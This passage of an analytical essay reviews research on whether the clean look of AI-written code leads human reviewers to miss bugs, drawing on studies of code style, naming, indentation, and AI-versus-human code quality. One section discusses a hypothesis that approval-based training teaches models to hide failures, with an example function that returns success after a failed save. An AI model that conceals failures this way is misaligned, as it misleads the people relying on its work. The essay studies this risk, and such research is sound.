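None of these experiments shows reviewers finding a bug because the faulty line looked untidy. Untidiness may even lead them away from bugs. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Albayrak and Davenport in which reviewers raised more false alarms and missed more bugs when code was badly indented and named.

*How Does Code Style Inconsistency Affect Pull Request Integration?* (Zou et al., 2019) compared the style of pull requests with the existing code in 117 GitHub projects. Projects were more likely to accept pull requests whose style was closer to their own, but this doesn't show that reviewers use style to find bugs. Maintainers may have taken an unfamiliar style as a sign of bugs, but they may equally have rejected it because they wanted consistent code. Newcomers are also less likely to know a project's style, its design or what its maintainers want, and any of these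 could lead to a rejection.

### When a familiar name or pattern replaces reading

Programmers don't usually work out what code does symbol by symbol. Jessup and colleagues distinguish bottom-up reading, which means piecing together the meaning line by line, from top-down reading, which means inferring what the code should do from a clue such as the program's title. Programmers who know a program well tend to read it top-down. This is efficient if the code does what the clue suggests, but risky otherwise.

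Soloway and Ehrlich tested the risk in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984). They gave beginning and advanced programming students short programs with one line or symbol missing and asked them to fill it in. Each program had a conventional version and one that broke an unwritten rule, such as that a variable's name should match its purpose. One program kept a running value in a variable called `max`. In the conventional version, the value started at zero, so the missing symbol was "greater than" and the program found the largest number. In the other version, it started at a very large number, so only "less than" made sense and the program found the smallest number despite the variable's name.

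The advanced students did well on the conventional versions but much worse on the others. A typical mistake was to give the answer that would have been right for the conventional version. Students who relied on the name `max` overlooked the starting value, even though it was on the page. This is closer to a missed bug than anything in the trust experiments, because the students had the code in front of them and misunderstood what it did. However, they were completing programs and had no reason to suspect that the code was wrong. A reviewer looking for bugs might be more alert.

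A beacon is a feature that signals what a piece of code does. Brooks introduced the term in a 1983 theory of how people understand programs. The standard example is the few lines that swap two values, which experienced programmers associate with sorting a list. In *Beacons in Computer Program Comprehension* (1986), Wiedenbeck asked people to memorise a short sorting program and write it down. Experienced programmers remembered the swap much better than the rest of the program, while beginners showed no such advantage. In experiments published in 1991, she found that readers could mistake a program that did something else for a sort if it contained a swap.

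Messy code can contain beacons too. In both versions of the sensor function, the total followed by a division is a beacon for "average", and the name also suggests an average. Tidying the code makes the beacon easier to see, which could make a reviewer more confident that he already knows what the function does. The careful description in the polished version could still alert him to the bug. The wrongly copied `maxChunkSize` in Ray and colleagues' data is similarly easy to miss, because a reader has little reason to stop at it unless he knows which limit belongs there.

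Names taken from working software can mislead as well. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six functions from production code did. Some saw the original variable names, and others saw single letters. The original names helped with three of the functions. There was no significant difference for the other three, which Avidan and Feitelson attributed to poor or even misleading names. A reader may not check how the code uses a variable with a plausible name, but would have to if it were called `a`. Nine people are too few for a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

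Comments could mislead readers in the same way. Alarcon and colleagues removed them from the 2017 experiment partly because programmers might believe a comment and ignore what the code did. The group then varied the comments themselves in *The influence of commenting validity, placement, and style* (Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues, 2018). According to Ryan and colleagues, this changed both trust and reading time even though the code stayed the same. The effect may depend on the kind of comment. *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020), a study of 51 programmers judging repaired C code, found no significant effect from including comments at the top of the file. A label attributing the repair to a person or a machine did have an effect.

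### Which mechanism has the most support

The overall impression code gives is the best-supported explanation for how its look affects trust, though not for how it affects mistakes. Two groups of programmers trusted readable code more, but the effect was small in the online group and both groups judged the same 18 classes. The evidence that higher trust leads to shallower reviews is much weaker. It rests on a difference in reading time that could have arisen without shallower reviewing and that mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the study.

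The best evidence on what causes mistakes is that people rely on familiar names and patterns instead of reading the code. Several researchers found this independently, using different tasks, and they measured whether people understood the code rather than how they felt about it. But their participants were trying to understand or remember programs, not find bugs. The evidence is weakest for local oddities, which attract the eye, because nobody has shown that this leads reviewers to the bug.

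The second premise therefore holds for trust and attention, but not yet for review depth. If the main danger in AI-written code is that readers see a familiar pattern and assume the rest, making the code messier would not protect them, because they would make the same assumption about `avgLast` as about `average_recent`. The risk would depend on how often the code does something other than what its names and patterns suggest.

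## How clean formatting helps reviewers find bugs

Messy code may lead a reviewer to look for bugs, but it is also harder to read. A reviewer struggling to see where a loop ends has less attention left for what the loop does. If this effect is large enough, the neatness of AI-written code will, on balance, help reviewers find bugs, even though they trust neat code more.

### The same six bugs in four versions

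In *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, Albayrak and Davenport (2010) directly tested whether clean formatting helps reviewers find bugs. They planted six functional defects in a Java program of about 100 lines and made four versions of it. One was otherwise clean. Another had ten naming defects, meaning names that broke conventions or meant nothing, and another had ten indentation defects, which included misplaced spaces within lines. The last had six naming defects and four indentation defects. Each of 88 first-year students inspected one version using a checklist.

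| Version | Students | Average bugs found, out of 6 | Detection rate | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23 | 2.22 | 37% | 5.61 |
| Bad names | 22 | 2.32 | 39% | 4.73 |
| Bad indentation | 19 | 1.79 | 30% | 4.74 |
| Both | 24 | 1.63 | 27% | 6.96 |

Students who had one of the two badly indented versions found 25% fewer bugs than the others. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), and indentation accounted for less than 5% of the variation between students. Bad names made no significant difference (p = 0.81). The four groups also did not differ significantly in the rate at which they found bugs (p = 0.096).

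The number of false alarms did vary significantly between the groups (p = 0.026). Students who had both kinds of mess raised 47% more false alarms than those who had one kind, but only 24% more than those with the clean version. The clean version drew more false alarms than either version with a single kind of mess, possibly because some students reported style defects that weren't there. The checklist told students to look for naming and indentation defects as well as bugs. Albayrak and Davenport do not say whether they counted reports of nonexistent style defects as false alarms.

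They also did not compare the versions in pairs. A rough calculation from their averages and standard deviations gives p = 0.11 for the difference between the clean version and the messiest one, both for bugs found and for false alarms. The evidence that messy formatting makes bugs harder to find therefore depends on combining the two badly indented versions.

The students had two semesters of programming experience and had never inspected code before that day's training. Albayrak and Davenport seated them by course section and some did not turn up, so their assignment to versions was not fully random. Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Indentation in Source Code* that Albayrak and Davenport also did not publish the program or describe the bugs. Bad indentation might have hidden one bug and had no effect on the other five.

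The checklist could have exaggerated how much messy code hinders bug finding. Students with a messy version had sixteen defects to report, while those with the clean version had six, so some students with messy code may have spent time on style instead of bugs. But the students with ten bad names to report found as many bugs as those with none. The extra reporting therefore can't explain the whole result unless indentation defects took longer to spot or write down than naming defects.

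A more important limit is that all four versions had the same six bugs, so untidiness did not predict the number of bugs and its cue validity was zero by design. Each student also saw only one version, so they could not use untidiness to decide which of several programs to read most closely. The experiment therefore measures how much untidy code hinders a reader, but not how useful untidiness is as a warning sign of bugs.

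### When the cost outweighs the warning

The invented company from earlier shows how two effects of messy code, hiding bugs and warning reviewers to look for them, might balance. As before, its 100 untidy functions have 30 bugs and its 100 polished ones have 10, and the reviewer finds 80% of bugs by close reading and 40% by skimming. If mess also hides a quarter of the bugs she would otherwise find, as bad indentation did for the students, she finds 60% of the bugs in untidy functions by close reading.

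| Code | How she reads it | Bugs found, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Half untidy, and mess hides nothing | Untidy half closely, the rest quickly | 28 |
| Half untidy, and mess hides a quarter | Untidy half closely, the rest quickly | 22 |
| All tidy | A random half closely, the rest quickly | 24 |
| All tidy | Everything quickly | 16 |

If messy formatting hides no bugs, tidying the code can only hurt the reviewer unless she reads more of it closely. If mess hides a quarter of the bugs, she does slightly better with tidy code as long as she still reads half of it closely, even though she no longer knows which half to choose. With that much close reading, tidying breaks even when mess hides a sixth of the bugs. But if she skims everything because the code looks neat, she does worse than before, and tidying breaks even only when mess hides half the bugs.

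The objection is therefore strongest for reviewers who closely read a fixed amount of code, regardless of how it looks. It also depends on how much harder messy code is to review, which seems to vary with the kind of mess.

### Descriptive names

In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (2018), Schankin, Berger and colleagues asked Java developers to find one defect in each of four 27-line pieces of code. Two pieces had a functional defect and two had a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. For each kind of defect, every developer saw one piece with short names, such as `input` and `result`, and one with more descriptive names, such as `notConverted` and `convertedInput`.

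One program was supposed to turn `text_in_notation` into `textInNotation`, but it called `lowercaseFirstLetter` where it should have called `capitalizeFirstLetter`. In the version with short names, these methods were `lowercase` and `capitalize`. Reviewers can tell more about what each step is for from the descriptive names, which makes it easier to notice a step that doesn't fit.

The 88 developers in the final sample found functional defects about 30 seconds, or 14%, sooner with descriptive names (p = 0.048). Names made no difference to how quickly they found syntax errors, which they could spot without understanding the program. The benefit was clear only among developers with at least seven years' programming experience, whose average time fell from 208 seconds to 160. The less experienced half's average fell from 238 seconds to 226, which could easily be chance. Schankin and colleagues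 did not test whether the benefit differed significantly between the two halves.

This may be why bad names made no difference to Albayrak and Davenport's first-year students, who had little experience to connect the names with. But the two experiments made different comparisons. Schankin and colleagues' later experiment compared tidy code with more informative code, since even its short names were ordinary, sensible words.

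Their results also suggest that developers can read good code faster without being careless. Developers could see only seven lines at a time and had to scroll. With descriptive names, they changed scrolling direction 24% less often and did not make more failed attempts to report the defect.

However, the experiment was not designed to measure how often developers miss bugs. The developers knew that each piece of code had a defect, and Schankin and colleagues excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts or ten minutes to find it. A reviewer doesn't know whether the code has a bug. Good names might save her half a minute, but she could use that time to check something else or to approve the change sooner.

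### Indentation

The largest measured benefit of tidy layout comes from an experiment by Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues. They showed ten students and ten professional developers Java programs made of nested if-statements and asked what each would print. Participants took an average of 48 seconds to give the correct answer when the code was indented and 134 seconds when it was not. *Indented vs non-indented if-statements* (2024), a reanalysis of the data, gives a similar ratio, with averages of 44 and 122 seconds.

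Indentation helps because it shows which lines belong together. When a condition is false, the reader can jump straight to the matching `else` instead of working out where the skipped part ends. Participants took 39 seconds on indented code that they could mostly skip and 60 seconds on indented code in which they had to check every condition. Without indentation, both kinds of code took about 145 seconds. In a follow-up by the same group, 27 people read randomly generated if-statements, and 17% of their answers were wrong without indentation, compared with 3% with it.

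These experiments removed all indentation from code made up entirely of branches, and reviewers rarely see code like that. The untidy `avgLast` has one short loop and no branches to skip, so its uneven indentation probably hinders a reader very little. Morzeck and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in industrial code.

Most of the twelve earlier experiments that Morzeck and colleagues list found that indentation had no effect. In a 1976 experiment by Shneiderman and McKay, people had to find and fix bugs in a Pascal program, and indentation made no significant difference to their scores. Bauer and colleagues, in *Indentation* (2019), repeated a 1983 study with eye tracking and found that the depth of indentation affected neither how accurately people answered nor how long they took. Morzeck and colleagues think the earlier experiments used programs that were too complicated, such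 as sorting algorithms, so the difficulty of the algorithm hid the effect of layout. That explains the conflicting results well, but a reviewer looking for bugs also has to understand the algorithm.

Misleading indentation is a more serious problem than missing indentation. Consider these lines of Java:

```java
if (ready)
    open();
    start();
```

If a call to `start` is indented under `if (ready)` but follows another statement, and there are no curly braces, the call appears to run only when `ready` is true. It always runs, because without braces the condition covers only the next statement. Langhout and Aniche tested such code on 132 novice developers, as Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2022) report in *A Systematic Literature Review on the Impact of Formatting Elements*. The odds of misreading it were about 56 times as high as for equivalent code whose indentation matched its behavior.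 When braces marked the end of the block, the misleading indentation had no significant effect.

Only a few kinds of mess have been shown to matter this much. Oliveira, Santos and colleagues found 15 papers that made 27 comparisons between ways of formatting code. Of these comparisons, 17 showed a significant difference, but some contradicted one another. None measured whether people could find bugs. Participants mostly predicted what code would do, answered questions about it or gave their opinions.

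Research on readable code more generally also rarely tests whether people find bugs. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2020) examined 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code, and only ten asked people to find and fix bugs. Another nine relied entirely on opinions, which are a poor guide to bug finding because people could prefer tidy code and still miss the same bugs in it.

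### Formatters and linters

Programmers had tools for tidying code long before AI systems wrote much of it. A formatter lays out code in a standard pattern without changing what the code does. A linter checks code without running it and flags anything that breaks a project's rules, and many linters also warn about likely bugs. A formatter would even out the indentation and spacing in `avgLast`, and a linter could flag the capital letter in its name. Neither would normally replace `d` and `n` with meaningful names, delete the comment where the programmer admits to rushing, or correct the division.

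Formatters make misleading layout less dangerous. In the Java example, a formatter would align `start();` with the `if`, so a reviewer could see that the condition doesn't apply to it. In most other cases, a formatter leaves the bug as hard to see as before and removes a sign that the author was careless.

Projects that adopted a formatter could therefore be used to test whether messy layout helps or hinders reviewers. Reviewers should have missed a larger share of functional bugs after the change if messy layout was a useful warning, and a smaller share if it mainly got in their way. None of these experiments or literature reviews compares the share missed before and after a project adopted a formatter.

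The comparison would be harder for linters, because a linter may catch some bugs before the review. Reviewers could then find fewer bugs even if they were just as careful. A researcher would need to know how many bugs remained when the review began, perhaps by planting some or by tracing later fixes back to approved changes.

*Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) reports that 26 of 323 review comments about making code easier to understand, or 8%, concerned spacing. Layout made up only about a tenth of the maintainability defects that Mäntylä and Lassenius counted. A formatter that made such comments unnecessary might give reviewers a little more time to look for bugs, but probably not enough to improve their results much.

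Formatters are also only a partial precedent for AI-written code, because they change only the layout. A reviewer whose team has used one for years already lacks most layout cues, so she loses little more when an AI system indents its code perfectly. But she could still have been relying on vague names, hasty comments or an unusual way of solving a problem, which a formatter leaves as the author wrote them.

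## Whether AI-generated code looks clean when it is wrong

Unlike a formatter, an AI system also chooses the names and writes the comments, so its code can look clean throughout. But the third premise holds only if reviewers can learn less about whether code works from the look of AI-written code than from the look of human-written code.

### Lost guidance and false reassurance

In an invented example, people write 100 changes, and 20 of them have a bug. Of the changes with a bug, 60% look messy, compared with 20% of the correct ones. Reviewers read messy changes closely and find 70% of the bugs in them, but they skim clean changes and find 30%. An AI system also writes 100 changes, 20 of them with a bug, but only 5% of the buggy changes and 5% of the correct ones look messy.

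| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Messy changes, which reviewers read closely | 28, of which 12 have a bug | 5, of which 1 has a bug |
| Clean changes, which reviewers skim | 72, of which 8 have a bug | 95, of which 19 have a bug |
| Bugs found | 10.8 | 6.4 |
| Bugs missed | 9.2 | 13.6 |

Reviewers find 4.4 fewer bugs in the AI-written changes, 6.4 instead of 10.8, for two reasons. The first is lost guidance, which sends their careful reading to less useful places. If they still read 28 of these changes closely but chose them at random, they would find 8.2 bugs, 2.6 fewer than before. The second is false reassurance. Reviewers read less closely when nearly everything looks clean, and so miss another 1.8 bugs. A team could recover those 1.8 by insisting on 28 close reads, but it would need a different clue to where the bugs are to recover the other 2.6.

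Tidiness by itself does not cause either loss. Suppose the AI-written changes looked messy in 60% of the defective cases and none of the correct ones. Only 12 of the 100 would look messy, fewer than in the human case, but all 12 would have a bug. Reviewers would still find 10.8 bugs with less than half the close reading. A study testing the premise therefore has to compare correct and faulty code from both humans and AI.

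The example probably exaggerates how much guidance reviewers lose. It assumes a correlation of 0.36 between mess and bugs in human-written changes, but the correlation between odd names and warnings in JFreeChart was only 0.10. If mess and bugs were uncorrelated, the only loss would be the 1.8 bugs that reviewers miss because of false reassurance.

A lower detection rate also doesn't necessarily mean that more bugs get through. If the AI system wrote 10 defective changes instead of 20, reviewers would find 32% of the bugs, compared with 54% in the human case, but 6.8 would escape instead of 9.2. In this example, fewer bugs escape in the AI case as long as the system writes fewer than about 13.5 bugs per 100 changes.

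### Why a model might write fluent code that is wrong

A language model learns to write code by predicting the next token in a large collection of text, including code that people wrote. The look of code is easy to learn this way because Python programmers nearly always indent by four spaces and join the words of a function name with underscores, whatever the program is for. But whether a function should divide by `window` or by the number of readings it added depends on what its callers need, and the model may not have been given that information. Many averaging functions correctly divide by the window size, so the wrong last line of `average_recent` is also a likely prediction.

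*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) provides some evidence that models reproduce mistakes that programmers are likely to make. The researchers asked models to complete single lines of code where programmers had introduced a known bug. GPT-4o wrote the correct line, or something close to it, in 32% of cases. It wrote exactly the same bug as the programmer in 28%, and something close to that bug in another 6%. Because the researchers chose lines that programmers had got wrong, the figures don't show how often the model makes mistakes in general. Some of the bugs may also have been in its training data.

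A model that copies a human bug copies its appearance too, so this result doesn't show that AI bugs look cleaner. But models tend to produce likely code, which should filter out some bugs more than others. Ray and colleagues found that buggy lines were, on average, more surprising than correct ones. A model should rarely call `setSuccess` in a file full of calls to `trySuccess`, but it could easily leave `maxChunkSize` where `maxHeaderSize` belongs. AI systems would then make fewer odd-looking bugs, and a larger share of their bugs would look normal. This is an inference from how the models work, and none of the studies below tests it directly.

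Spinellis adds that programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully, so the difficulty of the work acts as a check. That check is missing when someone reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed its automated tests. Reviewers have to judge whether they understand the change, and they may think they do because it is easy to read. This fits the idea that mess and bugs in human code share a cause. Butler and colleagues suggested that a clear name from a human author is some evidence that the author understood the problem, but a language model can produce an equally clear name because such names are common.

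Training on human approval could have a similar effect. Developers ask people to judge a model's output, then train the model to produce more of what those people prefer. Parris (2026) proposes in *AIRA* that this training teaches models to hide failures, an idea he calls the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis. People mark a program down heavily if it crashes, but may not notice if it returns a wrong result. A program that ignores an error can also pass a test that only checks whether it runs to the end.

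Parris didn't test this explanation. He suggests comparing models before and after such training, which would separate the effect of the training from the effect of predicting likely code. The next section describes an experiment on models trained on human approval.

### Whether AI-written code is tidier

In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of readability between AI and human code. They collected 1,735 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and 1,000 functions from open-source projects, all with Python code that people had written before 2022. They gave the same tasks to five AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. A program then scored the readability of each piece of code from features such as naming, layout and alignment. In tests on 360 snippets that people had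 labelled as readable or not, the program's accuracy was up to 77.5%.

Human and AI code got similar scores. The AI version scored higher in 57% of comparisons with code from open-source projects and in 51% of comparisons on LeetCode problems. With over 13,000 pairs, the overall difference was statistically significant but small (an effect size of 0.10 out of a maximum of 1). For LeetCode, Ye and colleagues used the human solution with the most votes, which is probably better than typical human code. The AI scores varied more from task to task than the human scores, so AI code still has some variation in polish that a reviewer could use.

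Two of the researchers then examined 1,000 pairs by hand and labelled the problems they found in the less readable version of each pair.

| Problem | Human versions | AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Too little commenting | 60 | 10 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor naming | 22 | 21 |

In these counts, human code appears less consistent in style and AI code more excessively complex. However, the two groups differ in size, since the human version was the less readable one in 733 of the pairs and the AI version in 267. If the counts cover all of these pairs, inconsistent style affected 8% of the less readable human versions and 6% of the less readable AI versions, a small difference. Excessive complexity affected 6% of the human versions and 18% of the AI versions. There are fewer labels than versions, so the counts may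 come from a smaller sample, in which case these percentages are wrong.

For each task in this part of the study, Ye and colleagues also used the most readable of the five models' answers. A reviewer normally sees only one model's answer, so ordinary AI code is probably messier than this sample.

In a separate experiment, they found that adding a description of the desired style to a bare request made the code more readable. The person writing the request can therefore change how the code looks without making the problem easier to solve. But together, the features of the request that they varied explained less than 30% of the variation in readability.

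Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori made a much larger comparison in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), using over 500,000 human-written functions from open-source projects. They gave three models each function's description and used static analysis tools to compare the models' code with the originals.

| | Human | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: average lines per function | 12.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
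| Python: functions with a warning | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Python: functions with a security warning | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: average lines per function | 13.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Java: functions with a warning | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Java: functions with a security warning | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, with fewer branches and a smaller vocabulary, but they drew more security warnings. A reviewer who took short, simple code as a sign of safety would have been wrong about this sample as a whole. The comparison doesn't show whether the simplest AI functions were the least secure. The models also had only a short description to work from, while the human programmers were writing for a real project.

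The study offers little evidence about surface cues because Cotroneo and colleagues excluded all warnings about formatting, naming and documentation, and evened out the indentation of the AI code before analysing it. Their "defects" are also warnings rather than confirmed bugs. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code were for using parts of a program that other programmers had marked as internal, which programmers often do deliberately. The ChatGPT code came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that is several generations old.

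The most common warning about AI-written Python was that a function never used one of its inputs. Unlike most of the other warnings, this one points to something a reader can spot quickly by searching the rest of the function for the input's name. If `average_recent` never mentioned `window`, the value the caller passed for it would have no effect. But an unused input can be harmless, because some functions must accept inputs that only other functions of the same kind need.

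The same group extended the comparison to C in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which covers 787,562 functions in total. They also measured style by training a simple language model on each author's code, counting all the human programmers as one author, and testing how much every other author's code surprised it. The distance between authors A and B is the average extra surprise:

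distance = ½ × [(H_AB − H_AA) + (H_BA − H_BB)]

H_AB is the average surprise per token when a model trained on A's code is tested on B's, and H_AA is the same measure for other code by A. The AI models' styles were closer to one another than to the human style. Improta and colleagues describe AI code as "templated" and warn that programmers developed their reviewing habits on human code.

A recognisable AI style is compatible with the third premise but doesn't prove it. The style could make it easy to tell who wrote the code without helping reviewers tell correct AI code from faulty AI code. In a project with both human and AI authors, a templated look could even become a warning sign if the AI made more mistakes than the people did.

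Improta and colleagues also tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and the problem persisted. Its code drew defect warnings on about two thirds of the tasks and security warnings on about a third. These proportions would be lower for ordinary work, because they had picked tasks for which earlier code drew many warnings.

### A vendor's count of messy AI code

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) gives a very different picture. CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, so it has an interest in showing that AI code needs more review. It analysed 470 open-source pull requests, classifying 320 as partly AI-written and the rest as human-written. Automated tools reviewed them, according to *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, a summary by the news site Help Net Security.

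| Type of problem | Frequency in AI pull requests compared with human ones |
|---|---|
| All problems | 1.7 times |
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 times |
| Readability | over 3 times |
| Formatting | 2.66 times |
| Naming | nearly 2 times |
| Error handling | nearly 2 times |

By CodeRabbit's count, AI code is messier than human code, and the gap is larger for readability than for logic, though human pull requests had more spelling mistakes and were slightly harder to test. CodeRabbit says it couldn't confirm who wrote each pull request, so it looked for signs of AI involvement and assumed people had written the rest. It also counted problems per pull request instead of per line. If the AI pull requests were longer, they would have had more problems of every kind even if the code was just as good.

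The disagreement with Ye and colleagues may be partly about what counts as tidy. CodeRabbit says that AI code "often looks consistent" but breaks a project's local conventions. A function called `average_recent` is good Python, but it is out of place in a project that calls all its other averages `mean_of_something`. Ye and colleagues scored isolated functions, so they couldn't detect this kind of mismatch. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, a review of 126 studies, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) also say that AI code often has unusual names and ignores a team's style.

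Reviewers who know a project well may therefore see many oddities in AI-written changes, but these may not help them find bugs. CodeRabbit's figures show that AI pull requests as a group had more style problems and more logic problems, but the two kinds of problem may not have occurred in the same pull requests. A model that breaks a project's naming conventions may also break its other rules, in which case an unconventional name would be a useful clue. But the model could also get names wrong everywhere, including in code that works, and then the names wouldn't help reviewers find the bugs.

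### Whether faulty AI code looks different from correct AI code

Ye and colleagues compared, in passing, the readability scores of AI solutions that passed their tests with those of solutions that failed, and found no significant difference (p = 0.27). This fits the idea that AI code varies in how clean it looks, but that its look is unrelated to whether it is correct.

Only about 5% of the solutions in Ye and colleagues' study failed, but even in the smaller of their two sets of tests, 224 solutions failed and 5,024 passed. By a rough calculation, samples of that size would usually reveal a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Ray and colleagues found that buggy and unchanged lines of human code differed in surprise by 0.56 for the smallest fixes, and by 0.26 when they included larger ones. The comparison isn't exact, because they measured single lines and Ye and colleagues measured the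 readability of whole solutions. Many of the solutions also answered the same problems, so they provide less information than the same number of independent solutions would.

The null result could also mean that the readability score is a poor measure of how AI code looks to people. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI code, notes that readability models trained on human code had only a limited correlation with developers' ratings of AI-written Java. In another study it covers, such a model had a correlation of 0.31 with human ratings of Java code. Language models' ratings had lower correlations with human ratings, at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. A reviewer might notice a difference between correct and faulty AI code that the score does not capture.

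Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, found a larger difference between correct and faulty code. They ran static analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with tests. Programs that passed the tests scored better on maintainability, and warnings about style conventions separated passing and failing programs most clearly. Style therefore carries some information about correctness, which counts against the strongest version of the premise, that faulty AI code looks as clean as correct code.

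Style warnings are also hard to use as a measure of how messy a program looks, because longer programs trigger more of them and harder problems need longer programs. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 5.8 style warnings on easy problems and 7.8 on hard ones, but its solutions to hard problems were three times as long, so the number of warnings per 100 lines fell from 47 to 21. Huang and colleagues also warn that a failing program may look short and simple because part of it is missing. A reviewer has to know what the program should contain to notice the missing part.

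*PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models on the correctness and maintainability of their code. The larger models wrote correct code more often, but the most accurate model didn't necessarily write the most maintainable code. When two or more models solved the same task correctly, their solutions differed substantially in quality, so a reviewer who took worse-looking code as a sign of bugs would have suspected code that worked.

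Older models left more obvious signs of bugs. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues found misleading names, repeated blocks of code, and helper functions unrelated to the task in buggy code from Codex, an early OpenAI model with the same name as today's agent. A reader can see a repeated block without understanding it, but has to work out what the code does to notice that a name suggests the wrong algorithm. Agents' pull requests still duplicate existing logic, as a later section describes. These signs would help reviewers find bugs only if they were rarer in correct code from the same model.

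The model's uncertainty while writing may be a better clue to bugs than the code's appearance. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that models' code was less often correct when its entropy, a measure of this uncertainty, was higher. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to dividing by `window` and 0.45 to dividing by the number of readings. If it writes the first, the line looks the same to a reviewer as it would with a probability of 0.99. A hurried person might have left a comment such as "check this". A tool could show reviewers these probabilities, which are not visible in the code.

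The bugs that people find hardest to diagnose also don't sound like ones that make code look messy. In a survey that Gao and colleagues describe, 34 practitioners and researchers said that most kinds of bug in AI code were easy to identify, especially with an editor that checks code as they type. The difficult kinds were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases. The bug in `average_recent` is an omitted edge case. The three difficult kinds are also the AI bugs that most resemble people's own mistakes, so part of the difficulty may be unrelated to AI.

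The evidence for the third premise is thin so far. It rests mainly on Ye and colleagues' null result, and they didn't measure how well the same readability score separates correct from faulty human code on the same tasks. Without that comparison, we can't conclude that the cues have become less informative. If the score is equally useless for human solutions to LeetCode problems, reviewers lost nothing when AI began writing the code. The case for false reassurance is a little easier to make, because it requires only that AI code looks clean and that reviewers relax when they see clean code. But CodeRabbit's count raises doubts about whether AI code looks clean to people who know the project.

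### Error handling that hides failures

If the old cues are weaker in AI code, reviewers could learn new ones. Parris argues that AI code tends to fail quietly, by continuing after an error as if nothing had happened. He gives an example of a function that reports success even when it fails to store some data. The same mistake could occur in the temperature monitor:

```python
def save_reading(reading: float) -> bool:
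    """Store a reading and return whether it was saved."""
    try:
        database.insert(reading)
    except Exception:
        logger.warning("Could not save reading")
    return True
```

The `except` line catches any error that occurs while the program stores the reading. If the database is full, the function logs a warning and returns `True`, so the rest of the program continues as if the reading had been saved. A test with a working database would pass. Someone skimming the code might even see the error handling as a sign of care.

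Parris wrote a scanner for this and related patterns and used it to compare 955 files from pull requests by coding agents with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. The AI files averaged 0.43 high-severity findings per file, compared with 0.24 for the human files. The scanner reported 263 findings about exception handling, the way a program responds to errors, in the AI files and 185 in the human files. But the human files had more findings about background tasks, 96 compared with 80.

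In an earlier comparison of 300 AI files and 300 human files, AI code had 1.3 times as many high-severity findings as human code, with almost no difference in Python. In the larger comparison, the gap was widest in Python, where AI code had 2.3 times as many. Parris attributes the change to a better choice of human files, but the change also shows how much the result depends on which files he compared. He designed the checks to find what he expected, and the scanner assigns severity by rules of thumb. He acknowledges that some flagged patterns are harmless or intentional.

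Other evidence on error handling is mixed. CodeRabbit found that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests. In Cotroneo and colleagues' Python sample, however, the human code had 13,157 security warnings about failing to check for unusual conditions, compared with 8,214 for Qwen-Coder and 1,539 for ChatGPT. Catching errors too broadly, as `save_reading` does, was also among the most common problems in human-written Java. The human functions were longer and did more, so there were more opportunities for these mistakes. These studies also combine two faults, missing error handling and error handling that conceals the failure.

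Parris's figures show that the pattern is more common in AI code, but not that it is a valid cue. It would be valid only if AI-written files with broad `except` blocks contained more functional defects than AI-written files without them, which he didn't measure. The pattern may still be useful as a prompt to check what information the caller gets when something goes wrong. In `save_reading`, this check exposes the bug. It wouldn't help with `average_recent`, which has no error handling and returns the wrong temperature without raising an error.

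## Experiments in which people judge AI-written code

Even if the look of AI-written code is a poor guide to its bugs, reviewers could compensate by distrusting the code because a machine wrote it, reading it more slowly, or relying on tests. The fourth premise is that they don't compensate enough and therefore miss more bugs.

A direct test would give reviewers AI-written and human-written code with bugs that are equally hard to find, and count how many they miss in each. It would also count false alarms, because a reviewer can avoid missing bugs by rejecting every change. None of the experiments below does all of this. Some used only correct code, and at least one planted bugs without checking who found them. Several kept the code the same and changed only what people believed about its author.

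### Comments on correct code

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, varied whether AI-written code had comments, one element of polish. They recruited 173 programmers online. Nearly half worked in IT, and almost a third were students in related fields. Participants had up to ten minutes to solve a LeetCode problem in JavaScript. They then received a ChatGPT 4 solution, with or without comments, and had up to ten more minutes to revise their first attempt. The researchers measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled the AI solution, ignoring comments so that copying one did not raise the score.

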